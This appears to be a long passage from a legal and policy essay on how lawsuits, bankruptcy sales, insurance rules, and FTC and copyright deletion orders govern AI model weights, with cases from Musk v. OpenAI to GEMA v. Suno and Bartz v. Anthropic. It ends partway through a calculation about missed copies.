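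Daily Journal reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI kept its models when it licensed them to Microsoft. If the charity lost anything, it was some of its control and some of the future profits. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had given the money without conditions and that OpenAI needed the new structure to compete with Google, according to The Decoder (2026).

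On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk said he would appeal. Because the claims were dismissed as too late, nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI misused charitable assets. The time limit that applied to Musk does not bind California's attorney general, who generally has ten years to bring a case about charitable property.

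A victory for Musk in his lawsuit might have changed who controlled OpenAI, but it would not by itself have removed any weights from Microsoft's servers. Competitors can also get some of the benefit of OpenAI's models without a licence through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of OpenAI's. Musk testified that his company xAI had "partly" done this.

### A watchful partner or a weaker board

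An investor with rights in the weights might make a developer more careful. Unlike most shareholders, Microsoft has the expertise to notice poor security, and it would lose a lot from a theft. If a theft cost OpenAI's owners $10 billion, a 27% shareholder would bear $2.7 billion. That sum is already part of the owners' loss, so it gives Microsoft a reason to watch OpenAI but doesn't raise the total amount the owners would want to spend on security. Microsoft might also lose sales of its own if a stolen model competed with Copilot. It probably has fewer such sales to lose since April 2026, because its access to the models is no longer exclusive.

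Microsoft's record as a check on OpenAI is mixed. The two companies set up a joint safety board to review powerful models before release. But Microsoft confirmed to The New York Times in 2024 that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft had used its copy to make an unreleased model available with less scrutiny than OpenAI's rules required. After the 2023 crisis Microsoft also got a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board, then gave it up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

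The events of November 2023 are better evidence that investors' rights weaken a board. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but Microsoft could offer the staff new jobs, computing power and the right to keep working with the same models. The directors risked being left running a company with no staff. They gave way partly because of Microsoft's licence, but also because many employees were loyal to Altman and a planned share sale, which would have made some of them rich, depended on OpenAI's survival. Without the licence, the staff would have had to start again at Microsoft, and their threat to leave would have been weaker.

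The October 2025 agreement also took away the board's power to exclude later models from the licence by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. An outside panel now has to verify any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to models even after AGI. This has some advantages, since a board could have misused the old power to escape a commercial deal. Microsoft also promised "appropriate safety guardrails" for these models but did not specify who decides what is appropriate.

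The safety committee can still order OpenAI not to release a model. If Microsoft already has a copy, the committee would have to rely on the licence or on Microsoft's goodwill. Microsoft sets its own dates for retiring OpenAI's models on Azure, so the two companies may withdraw a model at different times. In an emergency Microsoft would probably cooperate, because it would not want to be responsible for a model that OpenAI had called dangerous. Cooperation would be harder to secure if the risk were disputed, especially if large customers depended on the model. With Amazon and other hosts involved, the committee might need several companies to act at once.

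Outsiders may eventually be able to check whether OpenAI can recall a model. The company applied confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). US rules require a company that lists, as Anthropic did, to publish material contracts made outside the ordinary course of business. OpenAI would very likely have to publish its Microsoft licence, although it could black out confidential terms that it judged immaterial to investors.

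## Builder.ai, 23andMe and Spirit Airlines: models and data in bankruptcy

As of December 2026, no frontier AI developer has gone bankrupt. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) found almost no cases that could guide a court dealing with AI assets. The closest examples are Builder.ai (a start-up that exaggerated its AI), 23andMe (a genetic testing company) and Spirit Airlines. These cases give a fair idea of how American courts sell sensitive data, but not of how a court would sell a dangerous model. Existing rules would do little to protect a failing developer's weights, and people injured by its models would probably receive very little compensation.

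### Builder.ai's software

Builder.ai, based in London, built apps for businesses and advertised an AI assistant called Natasha that did much of the work. Investors once valued it at about $1.5 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025), the company had overstated its projected 2024 sales by 300%, which helped lead creditors to seize most of its cash.

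The seizure also ruined a deal with Amazon's cloud business. In a message that Silicon Canals reproduced, Builder.ai said it owed Amazon $88 million in overdue bills, and that Amazon had agreed to accept about half of that in four instalments. The Stack reports that Builder.ai cut 220 of its 770 staff a month before it announced its collapse on 20 May 2025. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 2 June.

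It is unclear what happened to the software. Management offered to help anyone who wanted to buy parts of the business, but The National (2025) doubted that any intellectual property would survive, and quoted a commenter asking when customers would get the code for finished apps they had paid for. The company may have had little else to sell. Chafetz and colleagues cite a press report that questioned whether human programmers had done the work credited to AI. Former engineers disputed this and said they had built a real code generator on top of other companies' language models. If they are right, Builder.ai did use AI to generate code, but it had no valuable weights of its own.

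### 23andMe's genetic data

23andMe sold DNA tests by post and had about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in Missouri in March 2025. Genetic data is unusually sensitive because a person can't change their genome after a leak, and because the data reveals things about relatives who never took a test.

The drug company Regeneron won the first auction for 23andMe in May with a bid of $256 million. Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, then won a second round through a new non-profit, the TTAM Research Institute, with a bid of $305 million, or about $20 per customer.

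Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia sued to stop any sale of the data without each customer's express consent. Neil Richards, a law professor whom the court appointed to review the sale's effect on privacy, also favoured asking for consent. TTAM instead promised to keep 23andMe's privacy policy, let customers delete their data and set up a privacy advisory board. Most of the states then dropped their objections, but California and several others did not.

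Some state laws restrict the disclosure of genetic data to third parties. 23andMe therefore planned to move the data into a new subsidiary and sell that subsidiary to TTAM. Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale on 27 June 2025. A failing AI developer could sell its weights in the same way. The buyer might then avoid some restrictions on transferring licences, though many licences also restrict a change of control.

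Walsh did not have to choose between money for creditors and privacy for customers, because the highest bidder had also agreed to keep the existing privacy policy. Customers could also protect themselves to some extent by asking 23andMe to delete their data, as about 1.9 million had done by June. People whom a dangerous model might harm cannot protect themselves this way.

### Spirit Airlines' emails

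Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May 2026, during its second bankruptcy in two years. *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies* (Lowenthal and Black, 2026) describes the airline's list of assets for sale, which included hangars, spare engines and landing slots, followed by a vague category for other intangible assets. In August, Google won an auction for the airline's internal data with a $10 million bid. Mercor, an AI hiring platform, was the runner-up at $7.5 million.

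The data included about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). Google paid less than two cents per message, even if the whole price is assigned to the messages. The sale also covered about 30 million lines of code but excluded 97.5 million passenger profiles, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). Google planned to use the data to improve its AI models. Records of how people in a large company work together are hard to find on the public internet, and they could help train agents to do office jobs.

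The flight attendants' union objected that the promised protections did not adequately cover sensitive information (Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*). Another objector said the sale improperly included its intellectual property. In October, about 120 members of Congress argued in a letter to Google and Spirit that removing names would not make the messages anonymous, because AI might identify people from a combination of details such as crew base and employment history (Office of Rep. Hoyle, 2026).

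Another complaint in the letter was that consumers have more privacy protection than workers. The Bankruptcy Code supports this complaint, because it requires a privacy review for some sales of personal information but counts only information that people gave a company to obtain a product or service for personal, family or household use. This covers a passenger's booking but not a flight attendant's email, so the union had to bargain for most of its members' protection.

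The union won several concessions and withdrew its objection on 9 November. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Google agreed to exclude medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identification documents. An independent assessor, chosen in consultation with the unions, will check the remaining data. *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Google must also keep the data confidential, process it in a secure environment and not try to re-identify anyone.

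Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. Google accepted less data for the same $10 million price. The excluded records were probably worth little for training, or Google cared more about completing the deal.

Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that someone could still identify employees if Google's data were copied, licensed or breached. The safeguards also give two outside companies access to the data, one to remove the personal details and another to check its work. That added access is reasonable in exchange for better privacy, but similar checks would be riskier with a file of weights.

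An AI developer's internal messages could be more dangerous than an airline's. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* notes that chat archives and code repositories record how engineers worked through technical decisions. A buyer could use these records to learn how to train a similar model or where the company kept copies of its weights. The archives would probably also contain confidential legal advice and other companies' trade secrets. Someone should review the archives before a sale, but a bankrupt company has little time or money for this.

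### How a bankrupt developer would sell a model

An American developer that can't pay its debts would usually choose between two kinds of bankruptcy. In Chapter 11, the existing managers normally stay in charge while they reorganise or sell the company. In Chapter 7, which Builder.ai used, a trustee takes over and sells the company's assets. Filing for either kind immediately stops most creditors from seizing property without the court's permission.

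Coinlive's *Builder.ai’s Cash Seized by Creditor Sparks Bankruptcy Proceedings* explains that in Britain, by contrast, an administrator, usually a specialist accountant, replaces the managers. Someone who had never worked at a British developer would therefore control its weights, and could normally sell them without asking a court.

Under section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code, a model the developer had trained before filing would belong to the bankruptcy estate, even if the developer's accounts recorded it at zero. The estate would also include copies saved during training and any trade secret rights.

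Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets the company or trustee sell property outside the normal course of business after notice to creditors and, if anyone objects, a hearing. If certain conditions are met, the buyer takes the property free of earlier claims, and a lender with a claim on the model has a claim on the sale money instead. Buyers pay more for property sold this way because they don't have to worry about the seller's old debts.

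Spencer Fane points out that the protection may shield a buyer from claims over how the bankrupt company trained a model, but not from claims over the buyer's own use of the model. If the weights contain illegal copies of books, the buyer could infringe copyright by copying the weights.

A bankruptcy sale also may not bind people who had no fair chance to object. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, a new company bought most of its business free of old claims. The old company had not told car owners about a dangerous fault in its ignition switches. In 2016 an appeals court held that the sale order could not block many of the owners' claims, because they had not received proper notice. If an AI developer concealed a known danger in its model, a buyer could likewise face claims despite the sale order.

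**The licences.** Section 365 lets a bankrupt company keep useful contracts, transfer many of them to a buyer and drop the rest. Non-exclusive licences for intellectual property are often an exception, because other laws let the licensor refuse a new licensee. According to Morgan Lewis, courts disagree about whether the bankrupt company may even keep such a licence for itself:

| Approach | Where courts use it | May the company keep a licence it can't transfer? |
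|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical test | Appeals courts covering Delaware, California and other states | No, even if it does not plan to transfer it |
| Actual test | Appeals courts covering Massachusetts, Texas and other states | Yes, unless it actually intends to transfer it |
| *Footstar* test | Bankruptcy court in Manhattan | Yes if the managers are still in charge, no if a trustee has taken over |

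A company that built its product on a licensed model could therefore lose the product by filing for bankruptcy in Delaware, where many large companies file, unless the licensor consented. According to Spencer Fane, courts have not decided whether a model trained on a publisher's articles becomes unusable if the publisher's training-data licence ends in the bankruptcy.

If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids transferring customers' personal information, the company can sell that information only after the court appoints a consumer privacy ombudsman and holds a hearing. The ombudsman advises the judge but can't veto the sale. It is unclear whether these requirements would apply to the sale of a model that has memorised personal details, since the buyer would receive weights rather than a list of customers. The Bankruptcy Code doesn't provide for a similar adviser on security.

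Section 554 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee abandon property that is worth very little or costs more to keep than it would earn. The property usually goes back to the bankrupt company, which by then may have no staff. An obsolete model could easily qualify, even if criminals could still use it.

In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), a bankruptcy trustee wanted to abandon a site containing toxic oil. The Supreme Court held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. This exception to the trustee's power to abandon property would apply to model weights only if such a law set rules for storing them, and American law does not yet require even a minimum level of security.

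### Who guards the weights

Security would probably start to weaken before the bankruptcy filing. Engineers who expect a company to fail look for other jobs, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that California law does not let employers stop them from joining competitors. Keeping twenty security engineers at $1 million a year each would cost $10 million for six months, or 1% of the price of a $1 billion model. A court can approve bonuses for such employees, but someone has to request the money while unpaid suppliers are also claiming it.

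The cloud bill is a more urgent problem. A cloud company generally has to keep providing its service while a bankrupt customer decides whether to keep the contract, if the customer pays for new use. In Chapter 7, however, most contracts end after 60 days unless the trustee decides to keep them or the court allows more time. Amazon normally deletes anything left in an account 90 days after the account is closed.

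Deleting a bankrupt company's model might be the safest outcome for the public, but a trustee would have to preserve the weights if the model could be sold. The cheapest way would be to copy them onto a few hard drives, which could end up in an accountant's office instead of a guarded data centre.

Bidders would also want to inspect the model. Chafetz and colleagues conclude from Builder.ai's failure that buyers need technical experts to check whether a company's AI is genuine. This is sensible advice, but it could give several bidders' experts access to the weights. The trustee could limit them to API tests and answer deeper questions by running the model for them on the estate's machines. Only the winner would receive the weights, after paying. In the Spirit auction, Mercor didn't need the emails to bid $7.5 million.

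The trustee's main duty is to get as much money as possible for creditors. Trustees also have a personal interest in the price, since in a large Chapter 7 case their pay can be up to 3% of most of the money they distribute. A trustee who chose a careful buyer offering $800 million over a careless one offering $1 billion could lose up to $6 million in fees and would face angry creditors.

Bankruptcy courts look for the "highest or otherwise best" offer, so a trustee can reject a higher bidder who may not be able to complete the purchase. In 1997 a federal court in New Jersey allowed a bankrupt charitable hospital to accept a lower bid that its board thought better served its mission. A public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, or a company with OpenAI's duties to a charity, could use this precedent to argue for a safer buyer. An ordinary company would have a weaker argument, unless it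 persuaded the judge that a dangerous sale would expose the estate to lawsuits.

After the sale, the buyer would want the estate to delete its remaining copies, but investigators might want them kept. Bloomberg Government's *US Prosecutors Sought Builder.ai Data After Sales Overstated* (2025) reports that Builder.ai told employees to preserve documents after prosecutors asked for its records. If a model had injured people, their lawyers might need the exact version that did so. A court could order a custodian with good security to keep one encrypted copy, but the estate would have to pay for it, perhaps for years.

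### Laws that could stop a dangerous sale

Export controls still apply in bankruptcy, so a trustee would need the same government licence as any other exporter to send controlled weights abroad. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has forbidden the sale of genetic data on more than 100 Americans to buyers from China and several other countries. That rule would have restricted the sale of 23andMe's data but would not apply to most AI models.

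The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, can review foreign purchases of American businesses, including bankrupt ones. When the battery maker A123 Systems failed in 2012, the Chinese company Wanxiang won most of it at auction for $257 million. CFIUS cleared the sale in January 2013. A123 had sold its military business separately to an American company, which shows that a trustee can divide a business to keep its most sensitive parts from a foreign buyer.

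CFIUS might not be able to review a sale of weights alone. Its powers over asset purchases depend largely on whether the assets amount to a business, and weights sold without staff, customers or contracts may not. The government could argue that a trained model is close to a business because it is ready to earn money, but nobody has tested this argument.

Competition law could block some of the safest buyers. Google or Microsoft would probably protect a rival's weights better than a small company would, but regulators might object to the loss of a competitor. The initial merger review in a bankruptcy sale lasts 15 days, half the usual period, although regulators can ask for more time.

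As with a lender's foreclosure sale, none of these rules would stop a careless American buyer. The bankruptcy judge could, because the court approves the auction rules and may limit bidding to buyers with adequate security. But someone would need to propose that limit and provide evidence for it. Congress could create a security ombudsman to do this, modelled on the privacy ombudsman and with the power to examine bidders in confidence. Even without a veto, the ombudsman would inform the judge, who otherwise hears mostly from creditors, about the danger to outsiders.

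### What injured people would receive

Suppose a developer's weights and other assets sell for $5 billion. Secured lenders have a claim on all of it and are owed $4 billion. The company also owes suppliers $1 billion, and people injured by its model have valid claims of $20 billion. The lenders are paid in full, which leaves $1 billion for claims of $21 billion:

$1 billion ÷ $21 billion ≈ 4.8 cents per dollar

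The injured people would share about $952 million and the suppliers about $48 million. These figures don't subtract the cost of the bankruptcy itself, including lawyers' and trustees' fees. The estate pays that cost before it pays creditors without collateral, which leaves less for them.

In 2023 hackers obtained information about roughly 6.9 million 23andMe customers. Law360 reports that the bankruptcy court let the company include up to $86.5 million of data-breach settlements in its Chapter 11 plan. Split equally among the affected customers, that would be at most about $12.50 each. They would probably have received less if the company had not had data worth $305 million to sell.

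An AI developer's injured users might recover less, because the event that injured them can also destroy the value of the developer's assets. A model that has just caused a disaster would be hard to sell to a reputable company. The trustee would then have less money for victims and be more tempted to accept a disreputable buyer.

### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Steven Shavell analysed the problem in 1986. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to be careful, but only up to the amount it can pay.

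Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of causing $20 billion of harm to others if it spends nothing on safety, and spending reduces that risk according to the earlier security formula. If it could pay the full $20 billion, its best budget would be $532 million, which would reduce the risk to about 3%. If it has only $5 billion, and that is the most it can lose, it would spend $216 million and leave a risk of about 6%. If secured lenders have a claim on $4 billion of that, the shareholders have only $1 billion to lose, so they would spend about $41 million and leave a risk of 14%.

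The lenders have no strong reason to demand more safety either, because they would be paid first from the $5 billion even after the disaster. The law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that liability works only if courts can make companies pay, and that companies can avoid paying by pledging their assets to lenders or putting them in separate legal entities. Computers had made complicated structures cheap to manage, so he expected more companies to use them, until few businesses had anything left for victims to claim.

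James White, another law professor, replied in 1998 that large public companies' accounts showed no such trend towards secured borrowing. Steven Schwarcz argued a year later that judgment-proofing often costs more than it saves, partly because suppliers and lenders demand compensation for the extra risk. The largest companies still borrow heavily without collateral. SpaceX replaced xAI's secured debt with unsecured loans and notes, which would rank those lenders equally with people who have injury claims against the same company.

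LoPucki's prediction was too sweeping, but his argument still applies to small or financially troubled developers. Such a company may be able to borrow only with collateral, and it may already have moved its best model into a subsidiary. It can also rent chips, so it can train or adapt a dangerous model without owning much.

How many AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from 2025, he concluded that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it but many start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and thought Anthropic might survive by raising more money. Anthropic's cash later rose far above $20 billion, even before its share sale. A $20 billion judgment would hurt the company but not bankrupt it, though a $500 billion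 disaster could.

Trout came to think that other industry problems matter more. Developers are racing for market share, many founders are overconfident, and safety research often benefits competitors as much as the company that pays for it. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if his company had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He seems right about executives who believe they are racing to build the most important technology in history, but his argument is less convincing for lenders and directors, who tend to care more about large known liabilities. The money would also compensate victims, whether or not it made executives more careful.

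### Insurance, capital and priority

Lawmakers could make more money available to victims by requiring insurance, requiring developers to set money aside, or changing the order in which creditors are paid. The table applies each option to the $5 billion bankruptcy above.

| Rule | Paid to injured people | Per dollar of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Current order of payment | $0.95 billion | 4.8 cents |
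| Injured people rank ahead of suppliers | $1.0 billion | 5 cents |
| Injured people, lenders and suppliers rank equally | $4.0 billion | 20 cents |
| Injured people rank ahead of everyone | $5.0 billion | 25 cents |
| $10 billion of insurance or money set aside, with the current order | $10.9 billion | 55 cents |

Paying victims before suppliers achieves almost nothing, because the lenders have already taken most of the money. Paying victims before lenders increases the victims' payment fivefold and gives lenders a strong reason to check the developer's safety before lending. Lenders would object that they can't judge such risks and would have to charge much more. They could also avoid the rule by buying the chips and leasing them to the developer, since leased chips belong to the lender, not the bankruptcy estate.

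Insurance can pay far more than the estate is worth. An insurer may also make a developer safer by inspecting it, charging more for dangerous practices and refusing to cover the worst companies. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident. Trout thinks insurance is more likely to reduce harm overall if it covers rare catastrophes, where competition gives companies little reason to be careful. He recommends a narrow legal requirement that a few major developers buy insurance, ideally from a specialised mutual insurer they own together. The requirement would bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research.

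Existing insurance policies would not do this. They almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim. If a foreign government stole a model and used it to shut down an electricity grid, the exclusions for war-like acts and infrastructure failure might both apply to the victims' losses.

American nuclear power has a system closer to Trout's proposal. Each large reactor's operator must buy $500 million of liability insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion. This gives each operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety. But the law that set up this system also limits the industry's total liability, so if damages exceeded the limit, victims would depend on Congress for the rest.

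Governments could instead require developers to hold cash or safe bonds. If a company pays 9% to raise money and earns 4% on government bonds, keeping $20 billion in reserve costs it $1 billion a year. Anthropic could afford that, but a start-up could not. The requirement would leave fewer companies with dangerous models, which would help limit proliferation but also protect the largest developers from competition. The money would have to be in a separate trust for victims, because a failing company might otherwise spend it or pledge it to lenders.

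Both kinds of protection have to outlast the developer. Liability insurance often covers only claims made while the policy is in force, and a bankrupt company may stop paying for it. Its weights could still be on somebody's drive years later. A legal requirement would need to make developers pay in advance for cover that continues after they close, or until someone can prove the last copy is gone.

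## Court and regulator orders to delete models

Since 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data. Copyright owners have asked courts for similar orders. A company can be made to delete a model even if it has too little money left to pay damages. But no public order has yet forced a leading developer to destroy a frontier model, and regulators have mostly relied on companies' own statements that they deleted the models.

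### The FTC's orders

Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) explains the principle behind it, that a company should not profit from illegally collected data or anything it trained on that data. The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users.

The clearest example is the FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had used customers' photos to train face recognition without their consent. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete the numerical descriptions it had made of people's faces without consent, and any model developed "in whole or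 in part" from users' biometric data. It had to confirm each deletion to the FTC in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand records on ten days' notice, interview willing employees and pose as a customer.

Everalbum, which renamed itself Paravision, said it had already deleted the data and algorithms when the FTC finalised the order, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. A year later it had to report in detail how it had complied, but it wrote only one sentence about deletion, saying that it had submitted the sworn statements on time. It also wrote that it had not trained the technology it was selling on Ever's photos and that this technology ranked among the best in the world, so losing the old models evidently did not ruin the business.

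WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled with the FTC in 2022 over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without parental consent. They paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and any models derived from it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC had not alleged that Kurbo trained any models, so there may have been no models to delete.

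The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. Under a settlement the FTC announced in December 2023, Rite Aid had to delete customers' photos and videos within 45 days, according to the HIPAA Journal, along with any models derived from them. According to the FTC, the company also had to tell third parties to delete theirs, and its chief executive had to certify compliance every year. Because Rite Aid was bankrupt, the settlement also needed the bankruptcy court's approval. In 2024 the FTC imposed similar terms on the antivirus company Avast, which had sold its users' browsing data.

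The FTC has since become less willing to order deletion. In 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, on the grounds that it burdened innovation (Hogan Lovells, *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, 2025). The order did not concern deletion, but its cancellation showed how the agency's priorities had changed. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that in March 2026 FTC commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures".

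On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given about 3 million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement did not require deletion, but Clarifai deleted the photos after holding them for nearly twelve years, and told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

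### When copyright law allows destruction

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of copies made or used in violation of the copyright owner's rights. The court may also order the destruction of printing plates, moulds and other articles that can be used to reproduce those copies. The Act defines a copy as any physical object that fixes a work in a form people can perceive or reproduce, with a machine if necessary.

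If the right prompts can bring out a novel's text from a model, a hard drive with that model on it could be a copy of the novel. The drive would also be like a printing plate, since it can produce more copies. But if the weights hold only general patterns of language, the drive is neither, even if the developer trained the model on pirated books. In that case, the developer might have to destroy the pirated books and pay damages, but could still keep the model. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked for the destruction of models that incorporated its articles.

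Even if a model contains a copy, a court "may" order its destruction under section 503 but does not have to, and it can choose any "other reasonable disposition" instead. A judge who found a few memorised articles in a large model could order something milder than destruction.

### Why London and Munich disagreed

Within a week in November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions about whether model weights contained copies of copyrighted works. The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any training had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that Stability had imported the weights and that they were an "infringing copy" because making them in Britain would have infringed Getty's copyright.

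In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court accepted that an electronic file can count as an imported article, according to Mondaq, but held that an article is an infringing copy only if it contains a copy of the work. Adde (2026) reports that, on the evidence, Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained or stored Getty's photographs.

The music rights organisation GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court ruled that memorising the lyrics in a model counted as reproducing them under copyright law. OpenAI had argued that its models learn statistical patterns and store no texts. The judges considered it irrelevant that the lyrics were represented as numerical probabilities, since simple prompts could retrieve them, often almost word for word.

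The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. GEMA showed ChatGPT reproducing the lyrics. Burges Salmon notes that Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. The London court therefore had no comparable evidence to consider. Models also memorise some works and not others, and they are more likely to memorise a famous song that appears on thousands of websites than an ordinary stock photograph.

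The Munich court went further in July 2026, in a case GEMA brought against Suno, a music generator. GEMA's staff entered a song's lyrics, title and style without describing the melody. Getting a close match took 176 identical prompts for one song and four for another. The court ordered Suno to stop storing six musical works in its models and to stop offering the model in Germany, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Roughly 800 such fines would equal the cost of the $225 million training run in the earlier example, though German courts can also detain executives who keep disobeying.

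An order to stop storing a work comes close to an order to delete the model, because a filter can stop a chatbot from reciting lyrics but leaves them in the weights. Conventus Law suggests filters, licences and retraining as responses to the OpenAI ruling. Only a licence or retraining would clearly deal with the stored copy, and for six songs a licence is much cheaper. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) reports that the court based the storage part of its ruling on copies held in Germany, so Suno could probably also comply by removing the model from servers there.

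None of these rulings is final. OpenAI is appealing, and Suno can appeal. The EU's highest court is considering a Hungarian publisher's case against Google that raises the same question about memorisation. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Taylor Wessing (2026) expects a ruling for Getty to cover only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion, because the web version runs on servers outside Britain. Such a ruling would discourage developers from distributing weights but leave them free to sell access from abroad. That might slightly slow the spread of weights, although nobody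 involved in the case intended this.

### What Anthropic had to destroy

The largest copyright settlement so far, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, did not require Anthropic to delete or change any model. A group of authors had sued over books that the company collected to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, which American law permits without a licence. He ruled against Anthropic on the more than seven million pirated copies it had downloaded to build a permanent library.

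Anthropic then agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment. It could keep files it was legally required to preserve.

The settlement did not require Anthropic to delete Claude's weights or the books it had bought and scanned. This follows from Alsup's ruling. The authors had not alleged that Claude reproduced their books for users, and once the judge had found the training lawful, they had little basis for demanding the model's deletion. Damages were also a stronger threat. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work a defendant wilfully infringes, or $72 billion for 480,000 books. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion that September.

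### Whether a valuable model is harder to delete

The owner of a more valuable model has more to lose from a deletion order, so it should check its training data more carefully. But a judge may be less willing to order the deletion of a model worth billions over a few songs in its training data. The table uses invented probabilities to show how these effects could combine.

| Model's value | Chance that a court orders deletion | Owner's expected loss |
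|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | $5 million |
| $1 billion | 5% | $50 million |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | $10 million |

On these numbers, the owner of the $10 billion model has less to fear than the owner of the $1 billion model. There are too few cases to show whether courts behave this way, but the FTC's targets so far, which include a photo app, a diet programme and a pharmacy chain, fit the top row. None had a model that investors valued in the billions.

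American judges have some legal grounds for this reluctance. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a patent owner who wins a case isn't automatically entitled to an injunction. The judge must consider whether money would be enough, how much each side would suffer, and the public interest. Justice Anthony Kennedy added that when a patent covers only a small part of a product, the threat of an injunction can give its owner undue leverage. A songwriter whose lyrics occupy a tiny part of a model could have similar leverage.

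The Munich court was less cautious, granting the injunction in the Suno case even after applying the *eBay* test. In the OpenAI case, it refused a six-month grace period and rejected the argument that the claim was disproportionate, because OpenAI had known since at least 2021 that its models might memorise texts (Thyagarajan, in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*).

Owners can also reduce their loss by delaying deletion. If a model's value halves every six months, as in the lending example, only an eighth of it is left to lose after an 18-month appeal. Suno had already released newer versions when the court ruled on versions 3.5 and 4.

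Deleting a model costs its owner less than developing it did, because the owner's engineers still know how they built it. In 2021 LexBlog argued that large companies could replace a deleted model within days or weeks. That is no longer realistic for a frontier model, but the developer would only have to repeat the final training run, not the research behind it. The developer would lose much more if it couldn't replace the data it was forbidden to use.

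A lender with a claim on the model would probably oppose deletion too, since it would lose its collateral. If the developer files for bankruptcy, the filing stops most private lawsuits, including copyright claims, but government agencies can generally continue to enforce laws that protect the public. A regulator could therefore still pursue a deletion order, although creditors, including people the model had injured, might then receive less.

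### Proving that every copy is gone

A sworn statement that a model has been deleted works reasonably well to stop a company from profiting from it. A company that secretly kept the model would have trouble selling it, because a former employee could report the company and whoever signed the statement could go to prison. The statement is much weaker protection against proliferation, because the model can spread from a single surviving copy.

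The company may not know where all the copies are. Suppose it has 20, on its own servers, backup drives and other companies' clouds, and has a 98% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the chance of missing at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

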